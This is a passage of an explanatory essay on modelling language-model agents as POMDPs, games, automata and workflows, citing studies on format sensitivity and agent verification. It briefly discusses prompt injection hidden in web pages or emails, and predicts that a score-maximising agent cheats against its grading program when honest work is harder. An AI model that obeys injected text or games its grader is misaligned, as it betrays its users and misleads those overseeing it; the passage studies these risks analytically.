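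The single-agent description fails when others respond to the agent's policy and not just to its past actions. Suppose an attacker can hide an instruction in either a web page or an email, and the harness has time to check only one of them. If the attacker uses web pages 70% of the time regardless of what the harness does, the harness should always check web pages, which stops 70% of attacks. An attacker who learns this rule will switch to email, and the harness will stop none. Choosing at random with equal odds stops half of the attacks whatever the attacker does. A finite POMDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, provided the agent can use its full history, so randomising has no advantage in a model that treats the attacker as fixed.

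A game gives that reason, but it requires much more information about what the other parties want and how skilfully they pursue it. Many games also have several equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no party can do better by changing only its own, and the theory may not determine which one will occur. Modelling most users of a coding agent as players isn't worth this effort. For example, a user who stops reviewing edits after ten good ones is reacting to what the agent did, and a suitable *T* can represent that.

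### The same state in different words

Renaming the states of an MDP leaves the best actions unchanged. If two texts describe the same situation completely, a solver acts the same way on both, but a language model may act differently.

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The current position determines the best next move. They described the same positions in prose, a labelled list, a matrix of numbers, and a dictionary of the kind programmers use. Each score is the average fraction of disks on the goal peg at the end.

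| Model | Prose | Labelled list | Matrix | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The largest of these models lost more than half of its score with the matrix or the dictionary, while Phi4 was hardly affected. One recurring mistake was treating the −1 that marks an empty place in the matrix as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B did best with the dictionary, but chance could explain its lead. Small differences mean little here, since the same model scored 0.46 with its full history in one experiment and 0.35 in another that appears to use the same settings.

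Another experiment replaced the history with the exact current position, taken from the simulator. Since this position is a sufficient statistic, a solver would lose nothing without the history. DeepSeek-R1-14B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.57 and Llama3.1-8B's from 0.15 to 0.27, but a model with 3.8 billion parameters couldn't use the position, and its score fell from 0.20 to 0.

These results come from formats that differ far more than two polite versions of the same request. All the models are open, none has more than 70 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues did not train them on the formats. The study therefore doesn't establish how much harmless rewording affects the strongest current models.

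Adding the wording to the state allows the MDP to describe an agent that is sensitive to wording, but not to predict which wording will help or by how much. The wording affects neither *T* nor *R*, so an optimal policy can always ignore it. Engineers can instead fix one format. Wong and colleagues point out that one can't judge a format without testing it with the model that will use it. Any measured success rate then applies to that pairing of model and format.

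### When a larger state helps

Adding the missing piece to the state keeps the description useful if people can specify that piece without first seeing the behaviour they want to explain. The action under way in a real-time task meets this condition because the harness tracks it, and a model that includes it makes predictions that experiments can check. Notes also meet the condition, since anyone can read the files. A model that includes the grading program predicts that an agent that maximises its score will cheat more where honest work is less likely to succeed.

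The user's wishes are harder to specify, because nobody can log them. Even so, the extended model implies that a stranger's text should not change what the agent is trying to do, so a successful prompt injection counts as a mistake.

Adding the wording to the state produces a description that explains almost nothing about the agent, because the only way to learn how the policy responds to a wording is to try it. A state that contains the full history has a similar problem, since it can be checked only by rerunning the same history.

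When a strategic opponent, such as an attacker, reasons about the agent's policy, the transition function changes whenever the policy does. Adding the attacker's plans to the state doesn't fix this, so it is simpler to model the interaction as a game.

### Agents as automata

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, leave out rewards and ask which sequences of inputs and actions an agent can produce. They treat the harness as a control program with some form of memory, in which the language model chooses at random among the actions that the program allows. They then classify agents by memory:

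| Memory that persists between steps | Class of possible sequences | Matching machine |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, bounded amount | Regular | Finite automaton |
| A stack of calls, in which each subtask returns to its caller | Context-free | Pushdown automaton |
| A store that can grow and that the agent can read and rewrite | Recursively enumerable | Turing machine |

Unlike a POMDP, the classification predicts whether an algorithm can verify an agent's behaviour. For example, an engineer might want to know whether an agent could ever submit code without running the full test suite. Existing methods can answer such questions for suitable models of agents with bounded memory or a strict stack. No algorithm can answer every question of this kind for agents with unlimited memory, such as a coding agent that keeps its own note files. Koohestani and colleagues recommend building agents with the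 weakest form of memory that the task allows.

They also calculate probabilities, after grouping an agent's detailed situations into a small number of abstract states. Suppose that after an edit, the coding agent runs the full suite 70% of the time, edits again 20% of the time and submits 10% of the time. After running the suite, it submits 60% of the time and returns to editing 40% of the time. If *x* is the chance that an agent that has just edited will eventually submit untested code, then

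*x* = 0.1 + 0.2*x* + 0.7 × 0.4*x*

so *x* is about 19%. If the harness refuses untested submissions, it is zero. The engineer needs no reward function, belief state or model of the repository for this, only a log of what the agent did. But the calculation requires the agent's odds to depend only on its current stage, and a model that reads its whole history may become more or less careful as a run goes on.

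This account is compatible with a POMDP. A finite-memory policy is a finite automaton that makes random choices, and Koohestani and colleagues obtain an MDP when the behaviour of some tools is unknown. In their MDP, however, the environment makes the choices that are left open. The analysis can find the highest probability of an unsafe outcome that any tool behaviour could cause, whereas the usual analysis looks for the agent's best policy. Their main results are theorems about classes of programs, so they show what engineers could verify but don't describe how current agents behave.

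### Agents as workflows

Many developers describe an agent as a workflow, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. Lee, in *Agents Are Workflows*, derives this description from an MDP. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Repeatedly substituting this equation into itself produces a graph with one node for each state at each time. The graph has no cycles, because time only moves forward. Lee then merges similar states, such as those with similar values or the same best action, to get a finite-state machine. He suggests that developers do this without realising it when they use common design patterns.

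A workflow for the coding agent might have finding the fault, editing, testing and submitting as its stages. Unlike an unrestricted POMDP, this description implies that runs will fall into a few recurring stages and that the current stage will be enough to forecast the next. That prediction fails if logs show the agent editing again after its first failed test but submitting after its fifth, because the testing stage would then need at least a count of failed tests. An engineer can also use the workflow to see where ordinary code could replace the model, for instance by always running the full test suite after an edit.

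Merging states can hide differences that affect which action is best. The harmful edit and the good one both lead to the stage "date test passed", but the best next action is to repair the code after the harmful edit and to submit after the good one. Merging by value would keep these states separate, but nobody knows the values for a real repository, so developers usually merge by stage name. If the state is the full history, the unrolled graph is a tree whose branches share no states. Lee's account simplifies the MDP and is not an alternative to it. He acknowledges that merging loses information, and he offers derivations but no experiments.

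### Whether language-model agents are normal agents

Perrier and Bennett (2025) take a more hostile view in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They argue that observers can attribute plans or goals to an agent only if they can distinguish it from its surroundings, it remains the same agent over time and across separate runs, and its descriptions and actions do not contradict each other. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions reliably, because the underlying models keep nothing between calls, give random outputs, react strongly to small changes in wording, and encounter the world only through text.

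Two of these features fit the formalism. A POMDP policy can be random, and it can be a fixed rule with no memory of its own, as long as its input includes the history. Perrier and Bennett reply that any continuity then depends on how someone selects and shortens that history. The compaction experiments support this, since whether agents followed a user's rule depended largely on whether the summary included it.

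Sensitivity to wording is a more serious objection. Suppose engineers start the coding agent 100 times from the same files and instructions, and it runs the full test suite before submitting in 60 runs. Its policy is random but may be stable. If the figure falls to 20 after a rewording that preserves the meaning, the agent's behaviour depends on more than its task and situation. In the Tower of Hanoi, changing the format had an effect of roughly this size on one model and almost none on another.

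Perrier and Bennett compare the role of language with a result about AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. Researchers first thought AIXI was optimal in a general sense, but its performance depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the language in which it describes possible worlds. Even an idealised agent can therefore depend on how it represents the world, though the comparison doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

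Perrier and Bennett predict that an agent's apparent goals will vary between runs and between equivalent prompts, and they propose measuring such properties before, during and after deployment. This prediction can't be derived from a POMDP, because the reward is taken as given and nothing in the formalism represents the same agent existing in two runs. Some evidence suggests that capable models are steadier than Perrier and Bennett suppose. Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of a model's answers to differently framed questions about the same case. But they tested beliefs in isolated decisions, while Perrier and Bennett's claim also covers goals over long runs.

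If they are right, engineers should not assume that an agent pursues one fixed reward or that its success in one run is strong evidence about the next. This would contradict the claim that the agent behaves like a good solver. The description of the task would still hold, because whether the tests for parse() pass does not depend on whether a single, stable agent wrote the patch.
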